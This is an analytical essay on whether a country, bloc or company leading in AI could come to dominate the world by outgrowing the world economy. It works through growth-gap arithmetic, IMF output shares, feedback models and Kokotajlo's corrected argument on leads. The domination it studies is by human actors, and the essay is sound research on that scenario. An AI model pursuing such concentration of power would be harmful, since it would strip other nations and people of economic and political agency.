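# Outgrowing the World Economy: Could AI Let One Country or Company Dominate Through Growth Alone?

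## What would it mean to outgrow the world economy?

A country or company outgrows the world economy when it grows so much faster than everyone else, for so long, that it ends up producing most of the world's output, without fighting a war or breaking a treaty. Suppose a leading country produces 25 units of output a year and all other countries together produce 75. If the leader's output then grows sixteenfold, to 400, while everyone else's doubles, to 150, the leader produces 73 percent of the total. The other countries' share has shrunk, but they produce twice as much as they used to.

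A milder shift of this sort has happened before, in what historians call the "Great Divergence", when the industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, raises the possibility that artificial intelligence will bring a second one. Tom Davidson of Forethought, an organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, had already considered a more extreme shift. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he asked whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99 percent of world output.

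### Output, shares and doubling times

Value added is a producer's sales minus the cost of the inputs it buys from others, so a baker who buys flour for $40 and sells the bread for $100 adds $60. A country's gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value added by all producers inside its borders in a year. Gross world product, or world output, is the same total for the whole planet. If the only producers in the world were this baker and a miller who bought no inputs, gross world product would be the miller's $40 plus the baker's $60, or $100. Adding up their sales instead would give $140, because it would count the flour twice.

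Comparing a company's revenue with a country's GDP overstates the company's size, because GDP counts only the value a company adds. A company with $100 billion in sales that spends $60 billion on chips, electricity and rented data centres contributes only $40 billion to GDP. GDP also counts output where it is produced, regardless of who owns the producer. If an American firm sells AI advice to a factory in Germany, the fee counts towards American output, while the value the factory adds counts towards German output, even if Americans own the factory. An actor could therefore own much more of the world economy than its GDP suggests.

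A country's share of world output is its GDP divided by gross world product. Davidson's essay for Forethought puts the US share at about 25 percent, which corresponds to market exchange rates. Converting at purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries, gives the United States a smaller share and China a larger one, so any claim about who has "half the world economy" depends partly on the conversion. Shares can change a lot in peacetime. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, the European Union fell from 27 percent of world GDP in 1980 to 14 percent in 2025. Its output did not shrink, but emerging economies grew quickly, and Germany and many other members grew more slowly than other rich countries.

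Growth is exponential when output rises by the same percentage every year. An economy that grows by 2.3 percent a year doubles in about 30 years and doubles again in the next 30. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives a good estimate of this doubling time. Davidson takes 30 years as the rough doubling time of countries in recent history. Two economies with the same doubling time keep the same relative size. He notes that an American economy eight times the size of the British one stays eight times the size for as long as both grow at the same rate.

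A country's share of the world economy rises only when the country grows faster than the rest of the world. The growth gap is the country's annual growth rate minus that of the rest of the world, with both rates continuously compounded (growth adds to itself at every instant rather than once a year). A country growing at 5 percent while the rest of the world grows at 2 percent has a gap of three percentage points. How far its share rises depends on the gap multiplied by the number of years it lasts.

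### What advanced AI would change

Growth rates in large economies usually differ by a few percentage points, and the gaps tend not to last. The argument that a larger gap is possible starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Council of Economic Advisers describes AGI as a hypothetical AI that can perform all the intellectual tasks humans can, but notes that people dispute the definition and that some require only "many but not all" tasks. Here AGI means AI that can do essentially all cognitive labour, the thinking work people now do.

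Some economic models assume more than this. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND modelling study, treats AGI as a perfect substitute for human labour in production, so a shortage of workers no longer limits output. Davidson's argument also assumes that AI automates physical work as well as thinking. An AI that does only cognitive work could design a bridge but not pour the concrete, and an economy with unlimited designers still needs physical capital such as factories, machines, robots, buildings and infrastructure.

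That is why two "explosions" appear in this literature. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965, in a passage that Bostrom (2014) reprints in *Superintelligence*. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. An industrial explosion is a rapid rise in physical output as automated factories and robots build more of themselves. If a robot factory can, in one year, make everything needed to build and run another like it, the number of factories doubles every year as long as materials and energy last.

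Bostrom gives some reason not to dismiss doubling times that short outright, absurd as they sound next to 30 years. He reports estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled about every 224,000 years in the age of hunter-gatherers and every 909 years under farming, and that the industrial mode of growth has a doubling time of 6.3 years. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks. Bostrom puts little weight on this pattern, rightly, since there are only two earlier jumps to go on. It shows at most that growth rates have changed enormously before. Davidson instead argues that growth after AGI would be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last, though he acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth by much.

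### Growth as a route to domination

Davidson starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage". By the definition the Forethought essay quotes, an actor has this when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition concerns what an actor is able to do, so a government could have such an advantage and never use it.

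The most obvious way for a country or company to dominate is by force, using a weapon, or a defence against other people's weapons, that lets it disarm or coerce every rival. It then has to win a confrontation that its rivals know they are in. A leader that dominates through growth instead builds factories, trains AI systems and sells products, all of which states already do. Its rivals' cities and armies remain intact, but the leader's share of the world economy grows. Davidson is interested in this route because it seems to need no aggression and no breach of international norms.

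That description is somewhat generous to the leader. In the version he finds most likely, the leader withholds technology from the countries it wants to outgrow, and they would hardly see this as neutral. Those countries would also still have their armies, and some might have nuclear weapons. Showing that the leader could produce 90 percent of world output therefore doesn't show that it could dominate the countries producing the other 10 percent.

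Sytsma offers a related concept that is closer to economics, the decisive economic advantage. It exists when an early lead in AI reinforces itself, so that gaps in productivity and income keep widening until nothing the follower could realistically do would restore the balance in time to matter. Unlike Bostrom's term, which refers to a level of power, Sytsma's describes a process, and a country could be caught in it while the gap was still small. Sytsma also distinguishes the capacity to dominate, which comes from having far more resources, from any political intention to do so.

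### Who could do it, and most of what?

The debate considers countries, trading blocs and companies. A single country has a government that can tax, forbid exports and stop parts of the country from breaking away, but no country today makes everything it needs. A trading bloc pools its members' output, and Davidson estimates that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world GDP. But the bloc has to hold together, and each member must trust the others not to outgrow it later in the same way. A company can keep its secrets and strategy under one management, which a country of competing firms cannot easily do. But it starts with a tiny fraction of the world's physical capital and operates under a government that could stop it. Davidson considers success by a company unlikely but "surprisingly plausible".

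Dominance can also be measured by an actor's share of gross world product or by its share of the world's research capacity, meaning the ability to discover new technology, whether through human scientists or through AI systems and the computers that run them. An actor could have a much larger share of one than of the other. For example, a country might produce a quarter of world output while its data centres hosted three quarters of all AI researchers.

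*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened an online reading-group discussion of the chapter on decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's book. One participant considered the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that even this (the equivalent of a ten-trillion-dollar budget) would leave the team with only a modest fraction of total output. He thought a sudden change in which resources are valuable was a more realistic danger. If AI research abruptly went from a small part of the world economy to the largest part, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent without having grown in the usual sense. Christiano judged this not too likely, partly because if people saw the change coming, prices and investment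 would shift in advance.

### How the idea developed

Hanson raised the question in blog posts in November 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined a company called UberTool that improves its own tools in private until it can dominate most industries, and asked what it would take to believe in such a plan. He did not believe in it himself, arguing that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, which one team cannot supply.

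Bostrom's book named this possibility and treated it more sympathetically. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) summarises the book's fifth chapter as arguing that a single AI project might get far enough ahead of the others to achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever those goals were. Hanson disagreed, writing in 2014 that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so "there's no one place to improve it". He could see no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than everyone else.

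Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain a decisive lead even if AI progress was gradual and spread over many competing projects. By 2019 many people in the field expected that kind of progress and thought it ruled out such a lead. Kokotajlo imagined an AI transition that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. In a transition that much faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should give the same advantage. The leader would not have to invent more than all its rivals combined, because it could use everything they published and keep its own discoveries secret. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would gain a decisive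 advantage this way at 30 percent or more.

Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of this argument. He had confused a lead in ideas, meaning the number of discoveries the follower lacks, with a clock-time lead, meaning the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. But if most of the acceleration comes from published discoveries that speed up both cars equally, the second car covers the gap in less and less time, and the lead in seconds shrinks. Kokotajlo still held that leads of a few months to a few years are common in technology and that one could prove decisive. However, such a lead is much harder to keep through rapid progress than he had supposed, unless the leader makes a large part of that progress itself.

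Davidson's essay, which Forethought published on 20 August 2025, moved the discussion from AI projects to countries and from technological surprise to economic growth. He calls the piece speculative and tentative. He concludes that the country that leads in AI, either the United States or China, could likely outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to prevent technological diffusion, meaning the spread of its technology to others by sale, copying, publication, movement of people or theft. He leaves open whether any leader would make that effort. He thinks the most likely candidate is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

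He sets aside whether other countries would use military force to stop a leader that was pulling away, and whether the leader could simply win dominance by force. Even on the economics, his confidence varies. In the summary, he says the leader could "likely" outgrow the world economy with enough effort, but by the end he is "pretty unsure" whether diffusion would keep the United States, or a bloc it led, below 90 percent of world output.

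## How large must the growth gap be, and for how long?

The growth gap determines how many years a leader needs to raise its output, relative to the rest of the world's, by a given factor. Let L be the leader's output and R everyone else's combined output. If L grows at a continuously compounded rate a and R at a rate b, then after t years L has multiplied by e^(at) and R by e^(bt), so the ratio L/R has multiplied by e^((a − b)t). The ratio therefore grows at the rate g = a − b, the growth gap, whatever the two growth rates are separately. For example, L/R rises as fast when the leader grows at 12 percent and the rest of the world at 2 percent as when the leader grows at 40 percent and the rest at 30 percent.

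If the leader's share of world output is s, everyone else's share is 1 − s, and the ratio between them is s/(1 − s). A share of 25 percent is a ratio of 1/3, half is a ratio of 1, and 90 percent is a ratio of 9. So the time the leader needs to go from a share s₀ to a share s is

t = ln[ (s/(1 − s)) / (s₀/(1 − s₀)) ] / g

where ln is the natural logarithm and g is a fraction (0.02 for two percentage points). To go from 25 to 50 percent, for instance, the ratio has to triple. The logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, and dividing by 0.02 gives 55 years. For a country that starts at 25 percent, roughly the American position, the formula gives these times:

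| Growth gap | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Years to 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 110 | 330 | 569 |
| 2 points | 55 | 165 | 285 |
| 5 points | 22 | 66 | 114 |
| 10 points | 11 | 33 | 57 |
| 30 points | 3.7 | 11 | 19 |

At the growth gaps that normally separate large economies, the leader needs generations to reach half of world output and centuries to reach 90 percent. No government has kept one economic policy for nearly that long. With a constant growth gap, going from 50 to 90 percent takes twice as long as going from 25 to 50, because the ratio of the leader's output to the rest of the world's must triple twice instead of once.

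Only the gap's total over the years matters, so it need not stay constant. Going from 25 to 50 percent of world output takes about 110 "point-years", which could be two points for 55 years, or five points for ten years followed by 30 points for two. A 30-point gap that closes after three years takes the leader from 25 to 45 percent. The leader then keeps that share if everyone grows equally fast, and loses some of it if the others grow faster.

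A 30-point gap is enormous by historical standards. If the rest of the world grows by 3 percent a year, the leader's output has to grow by about 39 percent a year, doubling roughly every two years. By the time it reached 90 percent of world output, after 11 years, it would produce about 37 times as much as at the start. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30 percent a year. In this example, slow growth elsewhere would keep the world below that rate until the leader produced about three quarters of world output, some seven years in.

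### Where the candidates start

At market exchange rates, the United States starts well ahead of China. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) ranks countries by the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) October 2026 forecasts, which put world output just above $128 trillion. The United States accounts for $32.64 trillion of that, or about 25.5 percent, and China for $21.55 trillion, or about 16.8 percent.

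At purchasing power parity the order reverses, with China producing 19.6 percent of world output in 2025 and the United States 14.6 percent (IMF, *Statistical Appendix*, 2026). American output is about $31 trillion on either measure, because purchasing power parity values every country's output at American prices. The American share is smaller because world output in 2025 was $210 trillion at purchasing power parity, compared with $118 trillion at market exchange rates (IMF, *World Economic Outlook*, 2026).

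The combined share of the United States and its allies is harder to calculate because the bloc has no official list of members. Davidson's rough figures in the Forethought essay are 25 percent of world output for the United States, 15 for the European Union, 4 for Japan, 3 for Britain, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia. They sum to 50.5 percent, so his statement that this bloc already has more than half of world output depends on a margin of half a percentage point in a sum of rounded numbers. Denar.mk's *Ранг-листа на економиите во светот*, a Macedonian news site's summary of the same IMF forecasts, puts South Korea's output at $2.25 trillion, and including it would bring the bloc to about 52 percent.

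At purchasing power parity, the bloc falls well short of half of world output, the point beyond which Davidson argues a bloc could outgrow everyone else even if the others traded freely among themselves. The 43 economies that the IMF classes as advanced together produce 39.4 percent. That list differs from a list of allies, since it includes Switzerland and Hong Kong and omits Poland, Hungary and Romania, but the differences are too small to close the 11-point shortfall.

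With these shares in the formula, the times come out as follows:

| Actor | Conversion | Share | Years to 50%, 2-point gap | Years to 50%, 10-point gap | Years to 90%, 10-point gap | Years to 90%, 30-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Market rates | 25.5% | 54 | 11 | 33 | 11 |
| United States | Purchasing power | 14.6% | 88 | 18 | 40 | 13 |
| China | Market rates | 16.8% | 80 | 16 | 38 | 13 |
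| China | Purchasing power | 19.6% | 71 | 14 | 36 | 12 |
| United States and allies | Market rates | about 52% | already there | already there | 21 | 7 |
| Advanced economies | Purchasing power | 39.4% | 22 | 4 | 26 | 9 |

The choice of conversion matters a great deal for slow growth but very little for fast growth. With a two-point gap, it shifts the date when the United States reaches half of world output by more than 30 years. With a 30-point gap, it shifts the date when the country reaches 90 percent by about two years. The starting share enters the formula only through a logarithm, and the whole result is divided by the gap, so when the gap is large, the relative size of economies today has little effect on the timing.

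Neither conversion is right for every purpose. Market exchange rates measure what a country can buy abroad, including imported chips and machine tools. Purchasing power parity more closely reflects the volume of goods and services a country produces at home, so it is probably the better guide to how many factories and power stations the country could build with its own workers. It is an imperfect guide, though, because it counts services such as haircuts as well as goods such as steel.

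A country's share of the world economy at market exchange rates can also change when its production barely does. Globes' *IMF to rank Israel as world's 25th biggest economy* (2026) attributes part of Israel's climb to a stronger shekel, and notes that Israel ranks only 50th at purchasing power parity. A weak yen has contributed to Japan's slide down the rankings. 凤凰网's *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越，降至全球第六* (2026) reports that the IMF expects Japan to drop from fourth place to sixth in 2027, even though it expects Japanese output to grow 0.7 percent that year.

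Today's growth gaps are far too small. According to SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026*, the IMF expects growth of 2.3 percent in the United States and 4.5 percent in China for 2026. With countries weighted by purchasing power, as in the IMF's world total, the United States is growing about 0.9 points more slowly than the rest of the world, so at that rate its share would shrink and never reach half of world output. China is growing about 1.7 points faster than the rest and at that rate would reach half in a little over 80 years. But the forecasts for 2027 are 4 percent for China and 3.4 percent for the world, which cuts China's gap to about 0.7 points and increases the time needed to nearly two centuries.

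Population limits how far ordinary growth can raise a country's share of world output. *The Shifting Weight of Nations*, a self-published data essay, splits that share into the country's share of the world's people, its price level and its productivity, and the price level drops out at purchasing power parity. The United States has 4.3 percent of the world's people, who produce on average nearly four times as much per head as everyone else. To produce half of world output, they would have to produce about 22 times as much per head, and to produce 90 percent, about 200 times as much. Better management and schooling could not plausibly achieve that. If AI systems and robots did the work, however, output would no longer depend on the number of people but on how many machines the country could build and run.

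### How fast countries have risen before

Given a country's share at two dates, the formula also gives the average growth gap between them. The British figures below are Davidson's, and the American ones come from *The World Economy* (2001) by the economic historian Angus Maddison. The American, Chinese and European figures are all based on purchasing power.

| Episode | Share at start | Share at end | Average gap |
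| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, 1500–1900 | 1% | 8% | 0.5 points |
| United States, 1870–1950 | 9% | 27% | 1.7 points |
| China, 1980–2025 | about 2% | 19.6% | more than 5 points |
| European Union, 1980–2025 | 27% | 14% | −1.8 points |

China's rise is by far the fastest of these. If a country with a quarter of world output could hold a gap of that size, it would pass half in about 20 years and 90 percent in about 60. But China began poor and grew largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had. A leader at the frontier has nobody ahead to copy, so I don't think China's rise shows that a leader could sustain a five-point gap.

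The United States came closer to being that kind of leader. An article quoted by the blogger rfmcdonald puts American output at $42 billion in 1850 and $312 billion in 1900, in 1990 prices adjusted for purchasing power. That growth, which averaged 4 percent a year, took the country from seventh place to first. Maddison estimates that it produced about 27 percent of world output in 1950, well below the half that popular accounts often give for 1945. Even the 27 percent was partly due to war damage in Europe and Japan, and the American share fell as they rebuilt. In Maddison's estimates, no country has ever produced half of world output. China came nearest in the modern era, with about a third in 1820, mainly because of its huge population.

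Davidson argues from the eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output that the country leading in AI could plausibly pass half of world output. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now 1 to 3, so an eightfold rise would make it 8 to 3, or about 72 percent of world output. China's ratio would go from 1 to 4 to 8 to 4, or two thirds of world output. Davidson is right to multiply the ratio and not the share, since eight times 25 percent would be 200 percent. While Britain's share was small, its ratio rose by nearly the same factor as its share.

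Applying Britain's eightfold rise to the United States is the weak step, because Britain's rise took four centuries, with an average growth gap of about half a percentage point a year. At that pace the United States would also need almost 400 years to reach 72 percent. Getting there in 20 years would require a gap of about ten points, and the British case gives no reason to expect one that large. The faster pace has to be justified by a separate argument about AI.

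Davidson also describes the eightfold rise as happening during the Industrial Revolution, but his figures start in 1500, more than two centuries before it. Maddison estimates that Britain produced about 3 percent of world output by 1700 and about 9 percent at its peak around 1870. If industrialisation explains only the rise after 1700, it roughly tripled the ratio of Britain's output to the rest of the world's. Tripling the American ratio gives 1 to 1, so with these better-fitting dates the analogy takes the United States to only about half of world output.

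Britain also started from a tiny base. An economy with 1 percent of world output can trade cloth for cotton and food with an outside world 99 times its size. The outside world is only three times the size of the United States, and would be less than half its size if the US share of world output reached 72 percent. A leader that large would have to produce most of its own inputs and sell most of its output at home.

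Britain, the first country to industrialise, never came near half of world output, and had less than a tenth when it lost its lead. According to the article rfmcdonald quotes, Britain's output in 1850 was $63 billion, against $120 billion for India and $247 billion for China. Adding India, which the East India Company largely controlled, brings Britain's total to $183 billion, still well below China's. By 1870, according to *The decline and fall of Britain* in the magazine Works in Progress, American industry was already 50 percent more productive per worker than British industry. British growth in output per person then slowed from 2 percent a year to little more than 1 percent between 1873 and 1899, and to 0.84 percent from 1899 to 1914.

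An AI leader might not stall in the same way. AI that could do all human work would change production far more than steam engines did. The United States would also reach half of world output by only tripling the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's, and Britain tripled its own ratio in under two centuries with much slower technology. I think the British case shows that a technological leader's share can rise several times over, but it is very weak evidence of how far or how fast an AI leader's share would rise.

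### Why research capacity could concentrate sooner

A country's share of AI research could reach a dominant level long before its share of output does. To match the rest of the world's output at market exchange rates, the United States would have to add about $63 trillion a year to its own, which would require building factories, power plants and houses on an immense scale. Dominating AI research would take much less investment. The Council of Economic Advisers puts worldwide corporate investment in AI at $252 billion in 2024, less than a quarter of 1 percent of that year's world output. Because the total is so small, a few large investors can change national shares of it within a few years.

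The Council reports that, as of May 2025, the United States had about 74 percent of the world's computing capacity for AI, roughly three times its share of world output. In the formula, that is a ratio of about 2.8 to 1 between American capacity and everyone else's. A 90 percent share is a ratio of 9 to 1, so American capacity would have to grow another 3.2-fold relative to everyone else's to reach it.

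If American capacity grew by 150 percent a year while everyone else's doubled, the gap would be about 22 log points, and the American share would reach 90 percent in about five years. Such rates are ordinary in this field. According to the Council, the computing power that developers use to train a model has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

The 74 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing clusters, and the owners of the missing clusters may differ from the owners of the recorded ones. If the dataset covers 15 percent and the United States hosts only half of the remaining capacity, the true US share is about 54 percent. The figure also measures where the chips are, not who uses them or for what. Much of the capacity in American data centres serves ordinary customers, many of them abroad, and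 is not used for research.

People also still do much of the world's research, and human research is spread more evenly across countries than chips are. The Council reports that the United States spent 3.6 percent of its GDP on research and development in 2022 and China 2.6 percent. At those rates and current shares of world output, the United States spends about twice as much as China at market exchange rates and about the same at purchasing power parity. So the American share of research capacity would move towards the American share of computing power only as AI systems took over human scientists' work.

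The concentration of chips has not produced a comparable lead in AI itself, either. The Council cites a Microsoft report that found that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and that the last of them, Israel, was just 11 months behind the United States.

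## Why might an early lead widen by itself?

At today's growth gaps, a leader would need generations to reach half of world output, so the case for outgrowing the world needs some reason for the gap to grow. Davidson's reason is that after AGI, an economy's size may help determine how fast it grows. A country that starts somewhat larger would then grow somewhat faster, which would make it larger still. The idea fits in one equation:

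g = kY^b

Here g is an economy's growth rate, Y is its output, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and b measures how strongly growth depends on size. Suppose two economies have the same k, but one is four times as large. If b is 0, both grow at the rate k and their shares never change. If b is 0.5, the larger economy grows twice as fast, and if b is 1, four times as fast. In both cases its share keeps rising. If b is −0.5, the larger economy grows half as fast and their shares converge. Any b above 0 also makes growth superexponential, because an economy's growth rate rises with its output.

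### How output could speed up its own growth

For most of history, rising output led to faster growth by increasing the population. More food supported more people, who did more work and had more ideas, which raised output again. Davidson (2021) notes that labour, capital and technology all increased as a result of rising output over the last 10,000 years, and that world growth accelerated significantly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, cites Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that the growth rate was roughly proportional to population size over the last million years. Then people in richer countries began having fewer children, and extra output stopped producing extra workers. Output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years.

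AI systems and robots could restore the loop, because a country can buy them with its output. In Forethought's version, more output pays for more labour, which makes more output. This loop alone doesn't make b positive. Suppose each robot makes goods worth a third of a robot each year, and the country reinvests 60 percent of what it makes. A hundred robots then add 20 a year and two hundred add 40. The stock grows by 20 percent a year, which is very fast by today's standards, but b is 0 because the rate is the same at any size.

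For b to be positive, each robot also has to become more productive as the economy expands, and research can make that happen. The economists Trammell and Korinek make a similar distinction between automating production fully, which would dramatically raise the growth rate, and automating research, which would speed up the transformation but might not bring it about alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes two feedback loops. In the technological loop, advances in one field of research speed up research in others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. In the paper's model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find.

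An early lead may also widen through learning by doing. In a reply to comments on the Forethought essay, Davidson argues that whoever builds more machines learns more about building them, makes better machines, and so doubles its stock faster. He adds that this assumes the number of units built limits learning, and that much smarter AI might learn more from each unit.

The size of b depends partly on how much output rises when a country duplicates every input to production. A standard argument holds that output would double. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), growth still runs away if output rises by only about 60 percent (an exponent of 0.68), because better technology supplies the missing 0.32. If output does double, the two effects add up to an exponent of 1.32. If a fixed share of output is reinvested, b is then 0.32 divided by 1.32, or about 0.24. An economy twice the size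 of another would grow about 18 percent faster, for example at 23.6 percent a year instead of 20.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a tighter loop within AI research, in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce and that workforce builds better AI systems. Limits on data and on computing power for experiments could slow the loop. Ord shows how a model of this kind produces the same equation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A doubles the AI labour from the same chips. With a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). The exponent λ reflects how much extra research comes from adding workers, and it is at most 1 because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. So b equals λ − β, and each improvement in AI speeds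 up the next only if λ is larger than β.

### The hyperbolic case

Forethought's chart of countries pulling apart uses b = 1. The growth rate is then directly proportional to output, and output follows the hyperbola

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 1.5 and the follower with 1, and k is 0.02. The leader then grows at 3 percent at first and the follower at 2 percent, both ordinary rates.

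| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate | Leader's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 3% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.25 | 4.3% | 2.5% | 63% |
| 20 | 3.75 | 1.67 | 7.5% | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 15 | 2.5 | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 150 | 2.9 | 300% | 5.9% | 98% |

The change seems small for the first twenty years, when the leader's share rises by nine points, about as much as America's did between 1870 and 1913 in Maddison's estimates. More than half of the total widening, measured by adding up each year's gap in growth rates, comes in the last three years. The follower does well throughout by today's standards. Its output nearly triples, and it is growing at almost 6 percent a year when its share falls to 2 percent.

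Meanwhile the leader's clock-time lead, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current output, stays constant. The follower reaches 1.5, the leader's starting output, after 16.7 years. It reaches 3.75, the leader's output in year 20, in year 36.7. Each country's growth depends only on its own output, so once the follower reaches 1.5, it grows exactly as the leader did from there, 16.7 years later. The clock-time lead stays constant for any value of b, as long as both countries have the same k. The gap in output widens because the leader grows far more in 16.7 years as its output rises.

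The result can reverse if the follower reinvests more of its output, which gives it a higher k. With b = 1, a follower whose k is more than one and a half times the leader's starts out growing faster than the leader and eventually overtakes it.

The value of b matters even more. With b at 0.25, close to the figure worked out above, and the same k and starting outputs, the leader's share in year 33 is 62 percent instead of 98, and it takes about 169 years to reach 98 percent. AI might raise k, making all growth start from a much faster pace. That would shorten the time but not change how much the leader has to grow to reach that share. Its output has to multiply about 60,000-fold with b at 0.25, compared with a hundredfold with b at 1. Davidson's chart therefore shows a rather favourable case for the leader.

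### The infinite endpoint

In year 33 and a third, the denominator of the leader's fraction reaches zero and its output becomes infinite. This infinity is an artefact of the equation. Ord writes that he isn't sure anyone in the field believes such a quantity will really go to infinity; they expect the model to stop fitting before then. Similarly, an exponential can describe the growth of an animal population well until food or space runs short.

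Ord's paper also gives a more specific reason to distrust the endpoint, based on generation time, the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. Output can reach infinity by a fixed date only if generation time keeps shrinking towards zero. A factory that builds factories will always need some minimum time to pour foundations and assemble machines. Once generation time stops falling, Ord expects the superexponential period to end. He also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential and still stay finite at every date. For example, if A's growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A, A rises as a double exponential.

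The lead widens even if output never becomes infinite. Suppose that in the example above no country can grow faster than 30 percent a year. The leader reaches that limit in year 30 and stays there, while the follower keeps accelerating and reaches it in year 46.7. By then the leader's output is about 148 times the follower's, and its share is 99.3 percent. From that point both grow at 30 percent and their shares stay constant. So b has to be positive only until growth becomes fast.

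### Counting a lead in doublings

A footnote to the Forethought essay makes the same point with simpler arithmetic. Suppose the leader's GDP is 50 percent larger than the follower's. At 3 percent annual growth, the follower needs 14 years to grow by 50 percent, so the leader is 14 years ahead. If both countries follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years contain seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower, or 99.2 percent of their combined output.

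If the leader is T years ahead and output doubles every D years, the leader's output is 2^(T/D) times the follower's, where T/D is the number of doublings that fit into the lead. The table gives the leader's share of the two countries' combined output.

| Clock-time lead | Doubling every 23 years (3% growth) | Every 2 years | Every 6 months | Every month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 years | 60% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
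| 3 years | 52% | 74% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1 year | 51% | 59% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 6 months | 50% | 54% | 67% | 98% |

A one-year lead matters very little today but would be overwhelming if output doubled every month. Davidson thinks it is plausible that both physical infrastructure and cognitive labour could double in a matter of weeks at the limits of technology. Ord similarly worries that a faster AI research loop would widen the gap in capability between the leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

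The weak part of the footnote is the 14-year lead, which Davidson calculates from the size of the economies. Size is an odd way to measure who is ahead. If two identical countries merged, their joint economy would be twice as large, and at 3 percent growth it would at once be 23 years "ahead" of an identical third country, with no better technology and no more machines per person. Size still makes some sense as a measure in a world without trade or copying, because the merged country could fund twice as much research and keep the results to itself. But a lead in technology may be much shorter, like the 11 months between Israel's best AI model and the American frontier. For an 11-month lead to become a 128-fold difference in output, output would have to double about every seven weeks.

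### Kokotajlo's lead in ideas

Davidson assumes that the clock-time lead stays fixed. Kokotajlo made a mistake on this point in a 2019 argument. In his model, many projects research technology, and each one either publishes a discovery or hoards it. Every project can use all the public ideas plus its own hoard, so the project with the largest hoard has the most ideas to work with, even if all the others together discover far more than it does. It also discovers slightly faster than the second-best project, so the gap between their hoards widens.

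He later realized that he had been wrong to treat this widening gap as a lead in time. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he assumes that a project's rate of progress is proportional to the number of ideas it can use, which lets him calculate both the gap and the lead in time.

Suppose first that no project shares its ideas. The leader has 150 ideas, the follower has 100, and each stock grows by 10 percent a year. After ten years they have about 389 and 259. The leader's advantage has grown from 50 ideas to 130, but the follower is still a little over four years behind, as it was at the start.

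Now suppose that most ideas are public. The world publishes 1,000 discoveries a year, which everyone can use, and the leader has 3,000 more that it keeps secret, giving it a three-year lead. Then research everywhere speeds up tenfold, to 10,000 public discoveries a year, and the same 3,000 secrets give a lead of less than four months. In Kokotajlo's illustration, the leader finds 10 percent of its new ideas in-house and gets the other 90 percent from the public pool. Here that would add about 1,100 secrets in the first fast year, for a total of about 4,100. The leader would then have over a third more secrets than before the speed-up, but its lead in time would have fallen from three years to five months. At that rate, it would take about 24 years from the start of the speed-up to rebuild a three-year lead.

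This meant that the leader's growing hoard no longer implied a lasting three-year lead. Kokotajlo concluded that for a project responsible for only a small part of general progress, holding a three-year lead through the transition would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century. In a discussion under the review, he added that the corrected argument leads to nearly the opposite conclusion, that a decisive advantage becomes harder to gain the more widely AI progress is spread. But he thought a single company would probably gain one if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years.

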